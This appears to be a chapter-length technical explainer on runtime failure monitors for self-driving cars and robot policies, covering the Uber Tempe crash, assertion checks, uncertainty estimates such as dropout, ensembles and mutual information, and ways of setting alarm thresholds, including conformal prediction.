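The software detected an emergency only in the last row of the table. By then the car was about 22 metres away and would have needed about 27 metres to stop with the hardest braking Uber allowed. The software then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do, and sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had been looking down towards her phone from about six seconds until about one second before the crash.

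A check that an object's class must not change would have fired 5.2 seconds before impact if it compared radar with lidar, or 4.2 seconds before if it used lidar alone. A more tolerant check might fire only after the class changed and then changed back. With the lidar data, it would have fired about 3.8 seconds before impact, still more than two and a half seconds before the software registered the emergency.

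Any such check would have needed its own way to link detections of the same object, for example by position, as the flicker check links boxes between frames. Whenever the object's class changed, Uber's software discarded its tracking history and treated it as new. A check that relied on the software's list of objects would therefore have found a series of different objects, each with a constant class, and raised no alarm.

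The NTSB's reconstruction doesn't show how often the check would have raised a false alarm. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the software may well have changed its classification of harmless bushes and parked bicycles on many of those trips. Uber gave false alarms as its reason for the one-second delay before braking. Choosing the right check is also easier after a crash than before one.

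How much an earlier alarm would have helped depends on the fallback. About 19 minutes before the crash, the software had alerted the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. If she had taken as long to respond to an alarm 4.2 seconds before impact, she would have had 1.2 seconds left. Automatic braking would have had a much better chance of stopping the car in time. The car was 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact, and a driver can stop from 45 mph in about 43 metres, including reaction time, according to the Highway Code formula given earlier.

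A much simpler condition might also have been enough. The car had a factory-installed Volvo system that warns and then brakes when a pedestrian is on a collision course. Uber had switched it off, partly because the Volvo radars used the same frequencies as Uber's. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's walk, assuming ideal sensors. In the simulations, the warning came 2.5 seconds before impact and braking began 1.4 seconds before. The car missed her in 17 versions, because slowing down gave her time to get across, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Automatic braking can therefore still work when triggered 1.4 seconds before impact, which is too late to alert a distracted person.

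Uber also fixed the learned system. Its later software kept an object's history when the object's class changed, and accounted for people crossing outside crosswalks. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber reran the crash data through this version and said the new software would have begun braking more than four seconds before impact. That is about as early as the lidar check on changing classes would have been triggered.

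### What is easy to check is often not what goes wrong

The car's software was designed to hand control back to the operator after faults such as a problem with a sensor or with data recording, but it reported no sensor or system failures during the Tempe trip. Its mistakes were in the classes it assigned and the paths it predicted.

In *How VLAs Fail Differently*, Gupta (2026) measured a similar mismatch in simulated robot manipulation. According to Gupta, the most common safety mechanism in the code that runs such models is a limit on the robot's speed. Gupta tested whether robots that break this limit more often are more likely to fail at their task.

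The test covered three networks that turn camera images into robot movements. VQ-BeT chooses movements from a learned set of discrete codes, Diffusion Policy gradually refines random noise into a movement, and ACT produces a short sequence of movements at once. VQ-BeT and Diffusion Policy had to push a T-shaped block onto a target. ACT controlled two arms with 14 joints in total and had to pass a cube from one to the other.

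Gupta's monitoring software, SafeContract, needs only the movement commands. For each attempt, or episode, it counted how often the commands broke the velocity limit and how often a joint's command reversed direction. It also measured jerk, or how abruptly the acceleration changes. The table gives the AUROC of each measure as a predictor of failure, where 0.5 is chance.

| | VQ-BeT | Diffusion Policy | ACT |
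|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity violations | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Jerk | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Direction reversals | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Episodes | 100 | 100 | 50 |

For ACT, counting velocity violations detected failures hardly better than chance. ACT failed in 19 of 50 episodes, and Gupta attributes these failures to wrong movements that looked physically valid. For Diffusion Policy, the score of 0.41 would mean that episodes with more violations were slightly more likely to succeed. Gupta suggests this is because successful episodes involve larger, more confident motions. It may also be chance, since the same network's jerk score of 0.41 has an uncertainty range of 0.30 to 0.54, which includes the chance level of 0.5.

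In a second experiment, SafeContract enforced the limits by cutting back any movement that broke them. Success rates went from 58 to 57% for Diffusion Policy, from 56.5 to 54.5% for VQ-BeT and from 62 to 56% for ACT, all changes small enough to be chance. If excessive speed had caused many of the failures, cutting it back should have prevented some of them. Gupta counted only failures at the task, but velocity limits are still worth having because a fast arm can injure someone even while it does its job perfectly.

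Direction reversals did much better with all three networks. Gupta interprets them as a sign that the robot is going back and forth instead of making progress. But all the episodes were simulated, and each score comes from only 50 or 100 of them. The measures also cover whole episodes, including what happened after a failure. A robot that has dropped the cube may keep moving back and forth until time runs out, which would raise its reversal count. The scores therefore show that reversals accompany failure, but not that they give advance warning of it.

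A limit on the share of movements that reverse direction would also be an assertion, and would take only a few lines of code. Gupta's results therefore count against the velocity limit but leave open whether a pass-or-fail check on reversals would work. Developers lack a way to know beforehand which condition to choose. Gupta found the value of counting reversals by comparing failed episodes with successful ones, and nobody could have derived it from a description of the task.

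A condition found this way may also stop working when engineers replace the network. On the same block-pushing task, jerk was a good indicator of failure for VQ-BeT but useless for Diffusion Policy. The closing assertions of the division function, by contrast, apply to any program that divides whole numbers, regardless of how it works internally.

Some failures do not show in the movements. An arm can reach smoothly for the wrong object without exceeding any limit on speed, jerk or reversals. As Gupta notes, whether a movement is right depends on the scene and the instruction as well as on the movement.

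### What survives of the argument

The argument succeeds against assertions that compare each output with a known right answer. A learned controller has no such answer during operation, and most of the errors that a perfect comparison would find are harmless. Passing a check therefore means much less than it does in the division function, since it rules out only one kind of error.

The argument is weaker against written conditions in general. A rule about a precaution, agreement between two sources or several seconds of behaviour can be broken before any harm occurs, and the class changes in Tempe did come before the harm. But someone has to think of the rule and then measure how often it raises false alarms, which decides whether it is usable. The evidence on false alarms is the thinnest. No figure exists for Tempe, and the best monitor in Yu and colleagues' test raised more than two false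 alarms for every true one.

This does not show that an uncertainty estimate would do better. It also has no correct steering angle for comparison, and high uncertainty about one image can be as harmless as one wrong angle. Yu and colleagues also tried a novelty score, which they adapted from the work of Stocco and colleagues for a simulator it was not designed for. It flagged at most three of the nine unsafe paths, but because of the adaptation, the result is weak evidence about such scores in general. An uncertainty estimate could have the advantage that nobody needs to anticipate the particular error.

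## Uncertainty estimates and what they measure

A steering network outputs an angle for every image it receives, however strange the image is. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal, 2018) gives the example of a network trained only on motorways that is then shown a dirt track. The angle alone does not indicate that it is a guess. An uncertainty estimate should be high for the dirt track and low for the motorway.

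### Noise and lack of knowledge

A network's output can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or randomness in the data, and more data of the same kind does not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so relevant new data reduces it. It should rise on an unfamiliar road and fall once engineers have added enough images of that road to the training set.

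Snow can raise both kinds of uncertainty. If the training images all show sunny days, the network has not learned what snowy roads look like. Snow can also hide the lane markings, so that one image fits several lane positions. Some of that uncertainty would remain even after training on images from a whole winter of driving.

*Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot's epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty about which movements the training demonstrations imply in a given situation. Aleatoric uncertainty arises when the demonstrators solved a task in several valid ways, or when chance affects how an object moves once the gripper touches it. A robot that could pick up a cup from either side may have high aleatoric uncertainty even though nothing is wrong. A monitor therefore mainly needs to measure epistemic uncertainty,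 which is harder to compute.

### Why a single network's probabilities can mislead

Some networks choose among classes instead of outputting one number. Michelmore and colleagues divided the simulator's steering range, from −25 to 25 degrees, into 200 classes of a quarter of a degree each. Such a network computes a raw score z for each class. The softmax function then turns the N raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

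pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_N))

Softmax only compares the raw scores that one network computed for one image, and those scores can be arbitrary when the image is unfamiliar. The largest softmax output is therefore not a reliable measure of the network's confidence.

Suppose a simple network chooses between left and right, and one of its inputs measures how white the road is. Every road in the training data had a whiteness of zero, so training never changed this input's weight from its random starting value. Say that value is 2 in favour of "left". On a snowy road with a whiteness of 5, the input gives "left" a lead of 10 over "right". If the other inputs balance out, softmax gives "left" a probability of 99.995%.

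A second network with the same training but a starting value of −2 would give "right" the same 99.995%. Both probabilities come from random starting values that training did not correct. Averaging the two networks' probabilities gives 50%, which describes the situation much better. The weights in a real camera network can be just as unconstrained for images unlike the training data, even though it has no input labelled "whiteness".

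*Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles* (Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues, 2025) describes networks for a student racing team's car that classified the road ahead as straight or as one of six kinds of bend. The researchers also tested them on 268 images of fallen cones, randomly placed cones and confusing turns, all kept out of the training data. On the regular test images, an ordinary network was right only 68% of the time, compared with 76% for a network designed to express uncertainty. Yet the ordinary network generally spread its probabilities less across the classes.

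### Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles

The two standard methods both obtain several predictions for the same image and measure how far they differ.

Dropout began as a training technique. At each training step, the computer switches off a random selection of the network's units, such as 5% of them, which keeps the network from fitting its training data too closely. Engineers normally disable dropout after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on while the car drives. For each camera image, the program does the following:

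1. It makes T copies of the image.
2. It runs each copy through the network with a different random selection of units switched off, which produces T slightly different angles, y₁ to y_T.
3. It steers by the mean of these angles and uses their variance as the uncertainty estimate.

mean = (y₁ + … + y_T) / T

variance = (y₁² + … + y_T²) / T − mean²

The full formula adds a term for the assumed noise in the data. This term is the same for every image, so it doesn't affect which images score highest.

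The justification is Bayesian. Many settings of a network's weights would fit the training data about equally well, and each pass with dropout approximates a draw from these settings. Where the data determine the answer, the draws should give similar outputs. How well this works depends on the dropout rate. Grewal and colleagues discarded networks with a rate above 40% because those networks could no longer complete a lap.

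A deep ensemble instead uses N separate networks. Engineers train them with the same design on the same data, but with different random starting weights and the images in a different order. The formulas for the mean and variance stay the same, with one angle from each network. Training moves every network's output towards the recorded angle on the training images, but nothing forces the outputs to match on unfamiliar images, as with the two networks whose outputs differed for the white road.

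An ensemble takes more computation to train than Monte Carlo dropout but can run faster. In Grewal and colleagues' measurements on a desktop processor, five networks took 2.5 milliseconds per image and 50 took 17.7, while Monte Carlo dropout took 13.6 milliseconds with 32 passes and 46.9 with 128. All of these times are short enough for a car that receives ten images a second. One of these steering networks takes up only about 4.7 megabytes.

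Neither method measures epistemic uncertainty exactly. Keller and colleagues cite evidence that the networks in an ensemble often end up similar, which makes the spread of their predictions too small. The spread can also reflect noise in the data more than a lack of data. An estimate that is too small everywhere can still work in a monitor if it ranks dangerous images above safe ones.

### The same steering angle with a different spread

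Suppose five networks steer the lane-keeping car, first on a clear road and then in snow. The numbers are invented.

| | Angles from the five networks (degrees) | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.2, 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.02 |
| Snow | −3, 1, 6, 0, 6 | 2.0 | 12.4 |

The car receives the same command both times. An assertion that the steering must stay within 25 degrees passes in both cases, for the mean and for each of the five angles, and a check for sudden jumps in the command would also pass. But the variance is 620 times higher in snow. Measured by the standard deviation, the angles typically disagree by 3.5 degrees instead of 0.14, and an error of one degree is enough to take a car out of its lane within seconds.

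An assertion could also detect this if it had the same information. The highest and lowest angles are 0.4 degrees apart on the clear road and 9 degrees apart in snow, so a rule that the networks must agree to within 3 degrees would pass on the clear road and fail in snow. The range limit misses the problem because it uses only the final command, and a graded version would miss it too.

*Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues, 2019) proposes a measure that is easier to interpret than a variance. It is the probability that a network drawn at random from those that fit the data would steer within a chosen tolerance of the actual command. With a tolerance of 1.5 degrees, all five networks in the example agree with the command on the clear road, but only one does in snow.

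Five networks are too few to estimate such a probability well. To be within θ of the true value, except with a probability of at most γ, the number of draws n must satisfy

n > ln(2/γ) / (2θ²)

This requires 185 draws for an estimate within 0.1 of the truth with 95% certainty. That is feasible with dropout, where each draw is another pass through the network, but takes a lot of computation with an ensemble, where each draw means training another network.

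A low variance doesn't prove the command is right. All five networks learned from the same images. If those images lack a certain kind of bend, the networks may all steer 8 degrees where 2 would be correct, and the variance would be close to zero.

### Entropy and mutual information

For a network that outputs probabilities, entropy measures how evenly it spreads them over the classes:

H(p) = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + p_N log₂ p_N)

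Entropy is zero when one class has a probability of 100%. With two classes, it reaches its maximum of 1 bit when both have 50%. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the average prediction, taken over all dropout passes or all networks in an ensemble. It includes both kinds of uncertainty. To isolate the epistemic part, mutual information subtracts the uncertainty that the individual predictions already contain:

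mutual information = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

Take a car that can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and four networks that each give a probability for "left".

| Situation | Probability of "left" from each network | Predictive entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the left is free | 99%, 99%, 99%, 99% | 0.08 | 0 |
| Both sides are free | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 1.00 | 0 |
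| The scene is unfamiliar | 99%, 99%, 1%, 1% | 1.00 | 0.92 |

When both sides are free, every network predicts that human drivers go left half the time. More training data would not change this prediction, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. In the unfamiliar scene, each network assigns one side a probability close to 1, but the side differs between networks, which indicates that the training data did not determine the answer. Predictive entropy is the same in both cases, and only mutual information distinguishes them.

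A controller can issue a dangerous command even when the mutual information is zero. Michelmore and colleagues (2019) show this with an obstacle in the middle of the road. A controller that minimises squared error picks the average of the possible steering angles, so if left and right are equally likely, it steers straight at the obstacle.

The problem also affects ensembles of steering networks that output a single angle. If engineers train them to minimise squared error, as is usual, they will all tend to learn the same average, and their variance will be low while the car heads for the obstacle. A network that outputs probabilities for separate steering classes would at least have high predictive entropy in this case. This is a reason to record both measures, although an alarm based on entropy would also go off when having a free choice is harmless.

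### Uncertainty and novelty

One common way to compute a novelty score uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. Engineers train it on the same images as the steering network, so it learns to rebuild familiar roads well. The novelty score is the reconstruction error, which is the average squared difference between the pixels of the original image x and the rebuilt image x̂:

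reconstruction error = ((x₁ − x̂₁)² + … + (xₙ − x̂ₙ)²) / n

SelfOracle, a monitor for simulated driving, uses this score. In the version that Grewal and colleagues tested, the autoencoder compresses each image into two numbers.

Grewal and colleagues point out that the method's main weakness is that the autoencoder is connected to the steering network only by their shared training data. If engineers replaced the steering network with a badly trained one, the score for any given image would stay the same. The score might rise later, once the bad steering had taken the car to the edge of the road and the camera showed an unfamiliar view. An unusual cloud could also raise the reconstruction error without affecting the steering.

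Random network distillation compares two networks of the same design. The first, called the target, has random weights that never change. The second, the predictor, learns to reproduce the target's outputs on the training images. The novelty score for a new image x is the average squared difference between their K outputs:

novelty(x) = ((u₁(x) − g₁(x))² + … + (u_K(x) − g_K(x))²) / K

Here u is the predictor and g is the target. The predictor can match the target's outputs only on images similar to those it trained on, which makes these outputs useful even though they have no meaning in themselves. The calculation uses neither the recorded steering angles nor the angle that the steering network outputs.

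Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* that, for infinitely wide networks, this score measures the same thing as the spread of an ensemble. In that limit, half the expected squared difference between predictor and target equals the variance of a deep ensemble trained on the same inputs.

In the limit, the formula for the ensemble's variance contains the training images but not their labels, so the variance is a novelty score. An ensemble trained on the correct steering angles and one trained on randomly shuffled angles would predict very different angles but have the same expected variance for every image.

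Real networks have a finite width and learn features that matter for their task, both of which the theory rules out. Zanger and colleagues checked the result on small networks with ten training points of three numbers each, a much simpler setting than a camera network trained on thousands of images. The gap between the two scores shrank as the networks became wider. Zanger and colleagues do not establish how the two methods relate at finite width, so only experiments can show how much an ensemble adds to a novelty score in practice.

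### Uncertainty from large pre-trained robot policies

Training five small steering networks takes little compute. Current robot policies, which are networks that turn a robot's observations into movements, can have billions of weights, and few users could afford to train several from scratch. Three methods from 2026 reduce the compute needed in different ways.

All three work with flow-matching policies. Such a policy starts from random numbers and turns them into a short sequence of movements, typically in about ten steps. At each step, the network outputs a "velocity" that specifies how to change the numbers. The random start allows one policy to produce several different movements for the same scene, as human demonstrators would. The variety of these movements therefore mainly measures aleatoric uncertainty. Estimating epistemic uncertainty requires either comparing different sets of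 weights or directly measuring how well the training data cover the scene.

#### Two fine-tuned copies

Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, take one pre-trained policy and fine-tune it twice on the same data in a different order. Their score, velocity-field disagreement, follows the path of one copy from random numbers to finished movement. At points along the path, it compares the velocities v₁ and v₂ that the two copies give for the same intermediate numbers x:

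disagreement = ∫₀¹ s/(1 − s) · E‖v₁(x, s) − v₂(x, s)‖² ds

Here s runs from 0 at the random start to 1 at the finished movement, and E is the average over random starts. The factor s/(1 − s) gives more weight to disagreements near the end. Römer and colleagues derived it from a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, so the score compares all the movements the two copies might produce, not just one from each.

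Velocity-field disagreement was tested as a failure detector in two simulated environments and on a real robot arm. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures it flagged and the share of successful runs it did not flag, was 72%. The best alternative, a novelty detector, reached 64%. The advantage came from fewer false alarms. Velocity-field disagreement left 81% of successful runs unflagged, compared with 58% for the novelty detector, which raised alarms for many unfamiliar scenes that the policies could handle. These figures imply that velocity-field disagreement flagged about 63% of failures and the novelty detector about 70%.

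On the real robot, the accuracy depended on how much computation the researchers allowed.

| Method | Balanced accuracy | Added time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Four copies | 78% | 251 ms |
| Two copies | 73% | 89 ms |
| Two copies, minimal computation | 70% | 32 ms |
| One policy with randomly disturbed weights | 68% | 29 ms |

The method in the last row adds random noise to the weights of the existing policy, so it needs no second copy. It scored only two percentage points lower than the least resource-intensive version that used two copies.

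#### Uncertainty in the last layer

*Coherent Moment Propagation* (Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2026) needs only one policy. It treats the weights in the policy's last layer as uncertain and the rest as fixed. It represents this uncertainty with a Laplace approximation, a bell-shaped distribution centred on the trained weights. The more a change in some direction would worsen the policy's fit to its training data, the narrower the distribution is in that direction. The method then calculates the resulting uncertainty in the finished movement.

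An earlier method, BayesDiff, got the second part wrong because it in effect drew new weights at every step. A policy has only one set of weights, so uncertainty about them shifts the velocity by the same random amount at every step. Suppose this shift has a variance of 1. Over ten steps, each a tenth as long as the whole path, it adds up to its full size, and the variance of the finished movement is 1. If the weights are redrawn at every step, the shifts partly cancel, and the variance is 10 × (1/10)² = 0.1. With 100 steps, it would be 0.01, so calculating the movement more precisely made the policy appear more certain.

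Coherent Moment Propagation corrects this by tracking how the movement so far depends on the weights. In three simulated manipulation tasks, Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues compared both methods with thousands of random draws of the last-layer weights. BayesDiff recovered 6 to 23% of the variance, while Coherent Moment Propagation came within 0.2% of the right value. This shows that the calculation is accurate, but not that the last layer contains all the relevant uncertainty.

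In a test with verbal instructions, the researchers kept the camera images the same and made the instructions vaguer, but the uncertainty estimates barely changed. They attribute this to the last layer's inputs, which may retain only what the policy needs to compute the velocity. When they added the policy's internal representation of the images and instruction as extra inputs, without changing its movements, the estimates rose as the instructions became vaguer. Some of that rise is arguably aleatoric, since a vague instruction remains vague however much data the policy has learned from.

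As a failure detector, the better of the method's two variants was right in 79% of runs on nine simulated tasks that the policy completed 30 to 70% of the time. That was the best result among methods that need only one policy. On another set of simulated tasks, ensembles of two separately trained policies did better.

The method saves storage but not time. For one policy, the distribution over the weights took up 75 megabytes, compared with 1.2 gigabytes for a second copy of the policy. Each decision took 1.85 seconds on a data-centre graphics chip with one policy and 3.38 seconds with another. None of the single-policy methods in the comparison took less than half a second. In 1.85 seconds, a car at 30 mph travels about 25 metres, so in its current form the method suits slow robots, or decisions made before a robot starts to move.

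#### Distance from the training demonstrations

Keller and colleagues avoid varying the weights altogether. They use the policy's embeddings, the lists of numbers with which it represents its inputs internally, and measure how far a new scene is from the training demonstrations. The similarity k between two embeddings is 1 if they are identical and falls towards 0 with distance:

k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / (2ℓ²))

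The constant ℓ sets how quickly similarity falls. With a single training scene, the uncertainty of a new scene would be

u = 1 − k² / (1 + λ)

where λ is a small constant such as 0.001. A scene identical to the training scene then has an uncertainty of about 0.001. At a distance of ℓ, the uncertainty is 0.63, and at three times that distance it is practically 1. The full formula does the same for thousands of training scenes and takes account of their similarity to each other, so that near-duplicates don't count twice.

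Keller and colleagues call the result an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, but the formula contains no movements, so it is a novelty score calculated from the policy's own view of the scene. Scoring 500 starting scenes took 0.8 minutes, while velocity-field disagreement took 38.8 minutes, nearly 50 times as long. The ratio depends on the set-up, since 38.8 minutes is almost five seconds per scene, far more than the 32 to 89 milliseconds that Römer and colleagues measured for two copies.

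The low-compute score and velocity-field disagreement ranked ten simulated tasks by difficulty about equally well, reaching 0.77 and 0.75 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the policy's success rates. But counting the training demonstrations for each task reached 0.82. Both methods had mostly measured which tasks the training data covered.

Distinguishing easy from hard starting scenes within a task was much more difficult. After further training, two versions of the low-compute score predicted failure with AUROCs of 0.57 and 0.61, and velocity-field disagreement did so with 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. About 44% of the variation in success came from differences between repeated attempts at the same scene, which even a perfect measure of the starting scene's unfamiliarity could not have explained.

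When Keller and colleagues deliberately changed the inputs, for example by blacking out a camera or rewording the instruction, the scores' AUROC for predicting failure rose to between 0.75 and 0.79. An instruction that named objects missing from the scene was also easy to detect, even though the instruction and the scene were each familiar on their own.

Even so, unfamiliarity predicted failure only imperfectly. The changes that one version of the score detected almost perfectly ranged from some that lowered the success rate by less than 20 percentage points to others that made the policy fail every time. Some changes to the scene that it detected only moderately well lowered the success rate by about 40 points.

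## Turning an uncertainty score into an alarm

An uncertainty score can't trigger a fallback until a program turns it into a yes-or-no decision. Usually the program compares the score with a threshold, and the choice of threshold largely determines how well the monitor works. Stocco and colleagues tested several versions of SelfOracle's novelty score on simulated drives through rain, snow, fog and darkness. One version used a simple autoencoder, another used a deeper autoencoder, and a third used a network that predicts each image from the preceding ones. The researchers set the thresholds to allow false alarms in 5% or 1% of cases under nominal conditions.

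| Version | AUROC | Failures caught, 5% setting | Failures caught, 1% setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple autoencoder | 0.907 | 72% | 60% |
| Deeper autoencoder | 0.911 | 56% | 11% |
| Image prediction | 0.915 | 10% | 3.5% |

The three versions have nearly the same AUROC, and the one with the highest caught the fewest failures. AUROC summarizes performance across all possible thresholds, including many so low that the alarm would sound almost constantly. A monitor in use has one threshold, usually a high one, and two scores with the same AUROC can perform very differently at that threshold.

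### Ranking and calibration

A score ranks well if it is higher before failures than at other times, which AUROC measures. A score is calibrated if it is a probability that matches how often failures occur. For example, about 10% of the stretches of driving with a score of 10% should end in failure. A score can have either property without the other.

Suppose two monitors score 100 stretches of driving, 10 of which end in failure. The first monitor gives those 10 a failure probability of 2% and the other 90 a probability of 1%. It ranks the stretches perfectly but is badly calibrated, since every stretch it scored at 2% ended in failure. With a threshold of 1.5% it catches every failure with no false alarms, but with a threshold of 50% it would never raise an alarm. The second monitor gives all 100 stretches a probability of 10%. It is perfectly calibrated but useless as an alarm, because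 no threshold separates the failures from the rest.

A monitor needs a score that ranks inputs well by how likely failure is, and calibration makes it easier to choose the threshold. If a missed failure is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, and an alarm always prevents the failure, the monitor should raise one whenever the probability of failure exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. That rule only works with calibrated probabilities. The variance of five predicted steering angles isn't a probability, so its threshold has to be chosen using data.

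Temperature scaling calibrates softmax probabilities after training by dividing a network's raw scores by a constant before the softmax step. Boursinos and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Assurance Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, call this very effective but point out that someone still has to choose a threshold.

Researchers also use the word "calibration" in other ways. Römer and colleagues use it for the rank correlation between a policy's uncertainty about each task and its success rate. Velocity-field disagreement scored between 0.44 and 0.71, depending on the policy, where 1 is a perfect match. "Calibrating a threshold" means setting it from past runs.

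### Fitting a curve to nominal scores

Stocco and colleagues set SelfOracle's threshold using only scores from nominal conditions, so they needed no examples of failure:

1. They computed the reconstruction error of every image from normal driving.
2. They found the Gamma distribution that best fitted these errors.
3. They put the threshold where only the tolerated share of the distribution, such as 1%, lay above it.

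A Gamma distribution is a lopsided bell curve for positive numbers, with a longer tail on the right. Its density is

f(x) = βᵅ xᵅ⁻¹ e^(−βx) / Γ(α)

where the shape α and the rate β are fitted to the data, and Γ(α) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. The reason for choosing this curve is that the reconstruction error is an average of squared pixel errors. If the pixel errors follow bell curves, their squares add up to roughly a Gamma distribution. The fitting method also assumes that the scores are independent of each other, which consecutive camera images are not.

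In the researchers' worked example, α is 15 and β is 392. The average score is 15/392, or 0.038, and 1% of the distribution lies above 0.065, so an image with a reconstruction error of 0.07 would raise an alarm.

The fit was good for some scores and poor for others. At the 5% setting, the simple autoencoder raised false alarms in 5.2% of nominal cases and the deeper one in 4.5%, but the image-prediction version raised none. Its threshold was too high for its scores, which probably explains part of its poor result. False alarms, raised where the car drove safely, became more common in bad weather. At the 1% setting, the simple autoencoder's rate rose from 0.2% in nominal conditions to 5.3% in bad weather.

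### From a rate to alarms per hour

A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1% can still raise many false alarms because it makes so many checks. If the car in the worked example checks one image a second, it makes 3,600 checks an hour and would raise about 36 false alarms.

| Chance of a false alarm per check | Threshold | Average number of false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.056 | 180 an hour |
| 1% | 0.065 | 36 an hour |
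| 0.1% | 0.076 | One every 17 minutes |
| 0.01% | 0.086 | One every 2.8 hours |
| 0.001% | 0.096 | One every 28 hours |

If each alarm triggered the brakes, even one every 2.8 hours would be a lot. But false alarms tend to come in clusters, because neighbouring images are similar. Stocco and colleagues count a cluster as one alarm, since the first alarm would already have started the fallback, so a driver would notice fewer separate alarms than the table suggests.

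Low rates like these depend on the far end of the fitted curve, where there is little data to check it. Only about one in 10,000 nominal images should score above the 0.01% threshold. The rate is also sensitive to small shifts in the scores. The thresholds for 0.1% and 0.01% are only 0.01 apart, about one standard deviation of the scores. If a dirty lens increased every score by that much, a monitor designed for one false alarm every 2.8 hours would raise one every 17 minutes.

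Grewal and colleagues tried the same five rates for their steering ensembles, but they used the test data to pick the best rate for each method. They also changed the rate to refer to short, non-overlapping windows of each drive, by taking the highest score in each window and fitting the Gamma distribution to these maxima.

Fitting the threshold to window maxima avoids the common mistake of treating the false-alarm rate per image as the rate per window. Suppose a window contains 30 images and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm. If the images were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in the window would be 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%. The real figure is lower by an unknown amount because the images are similar. A threshold fitted to the maxima already accounts for this similarity, so nobody has to estimate its effect. The argument for the Gamma distribution based on squared pixel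 errors does not apply to the maxima of steering variances, so here the distribution is just a convenient shape.

### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets a threshold without assuming any particular curve. The "split" version uses past runs that engineers kept out of training. Suppose a robot arm has completed 19 such runs successfully, and its users will tolerate a false alarm in 10% of successful runs. The threshold comes from three steps:

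1. Find the highest score in each of the 19 runs.
2. Sort these 19 maxima from lowest to highest.
3. Use the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here n is the number of runs and α is the tolerance, so k = 20 × 0.9 = 18.

If the three highest maxima are 3.1, 3.4 and 5.2, the 18th smallest is 3.4. The monitor will raise an alarm as soon as the score in a new run goes above 3.4.

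If the new run is successful and of the same kind as the other 19, its maximum score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all 20 maximums are sorted. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top two places, which has a 2 in 20, or 10%, chance of happening. This holds for any score, however poor, and any distribution of scores.

A tolerance of 10% requires at least 9 successful runs, 1% requires 99, and 0.01% requires 9,999. With fewer runs, k would be larger than n, and even the highest maximum would be too low a threshold.

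The "+ 1" in the formula matters when there are few runs. Römer and colleagues set their thresholds at the 90th percentile of the maxima, using 20 successful runs per task in simulation and 10 on the real robot. With 20 runs, the 90th percentile is roughly the 18th smallest maximum, which allows a false-alarm rate of up to 3 in 21, or 14%. With 10 runs, the rate could reach 2 in 11, or 18%. Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026), in *Robot-WATCHDOG*, also use the plain percentile and warn that their tolerances are therefore only approximate.

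Even with the right formula, the 10% is an average over all the sets of 19 runs that the engineers might have collected. A particular set may contain unusually low scores, which would make the threshold too low. The chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds 20% is about 8%. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a stricter threshold that keeps the rate within the tolerance with a chosen probability. In the simplest case, engineers could collect 29 successful runs and set the threshold at the highest score in any of them. The rate would exceed 10% only if the maximum scores of all 29 runs fell below the top tenth of the distribution, which has a probability of 0.9²⁹, or about 5%.

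### Thresholds that change during a run

A constant threshold can miss abnormal scores when some parts of a task always produce higher scores than others. Suppose a robot's score is usually around 2 while it reaches for a cup and around 6 while it grasps the cup. To avoid false alarms, a constant threshold has to be above the usual peak, at 9 for example, so a score of 7 during the reach would raise no alarm even though it is far above normal for that stage.

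A time-varying threshold follows the usual course of the score. *Foresight* (2026), which describes a failure detector for robot arms, defines it as

thresholdₜ = meanₜ + q × spreadₜ

The mean and the spread come from successful runs and vary with time t. To find q, the method takes the largest amount by which each calibration run's score rose above the mean, in units of the spread. It then sets q from these values the same way it would set a constant threshold. With a margin of 3 throughout, the threshold in the example would be 5 during the reach and 9 during the grasp, so a score of 7 during the reach would raise an alarm.

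Because q comes from the largest excess in each run, the tolerance still applies to whole runs and not to single moments. Rolland and colleagues estimate the mean from one group of runs and set the width from another. When a run lasts longer than any in the calibration data, they keep the last value of the threshold. The method suits tasks with a clear start and a regular sequence of steps, because a robot that is merely slow may still be reaching when the threshold has already risen for the grasp.

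When Rolland and colleagues added such thresholds to the failure detectors they were comparing, the ranking of the methods changed. One of their own two scores worked best at tolerances of 5 to 15%, while the other, the error of a network that predicts how objects will move, became competitive only at 85 to 99%. Their main results are averages over tolerances from 80 to 95%, which would in principle allow a false alarm in most successful runs. At a tolerance of 99%, the monitor flagged 10 to 15% of the moments in normal operation. This is consistent with the tolerance, because a single flagged moment makes the whole run count as a false alarm.

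### What the guarantee covers

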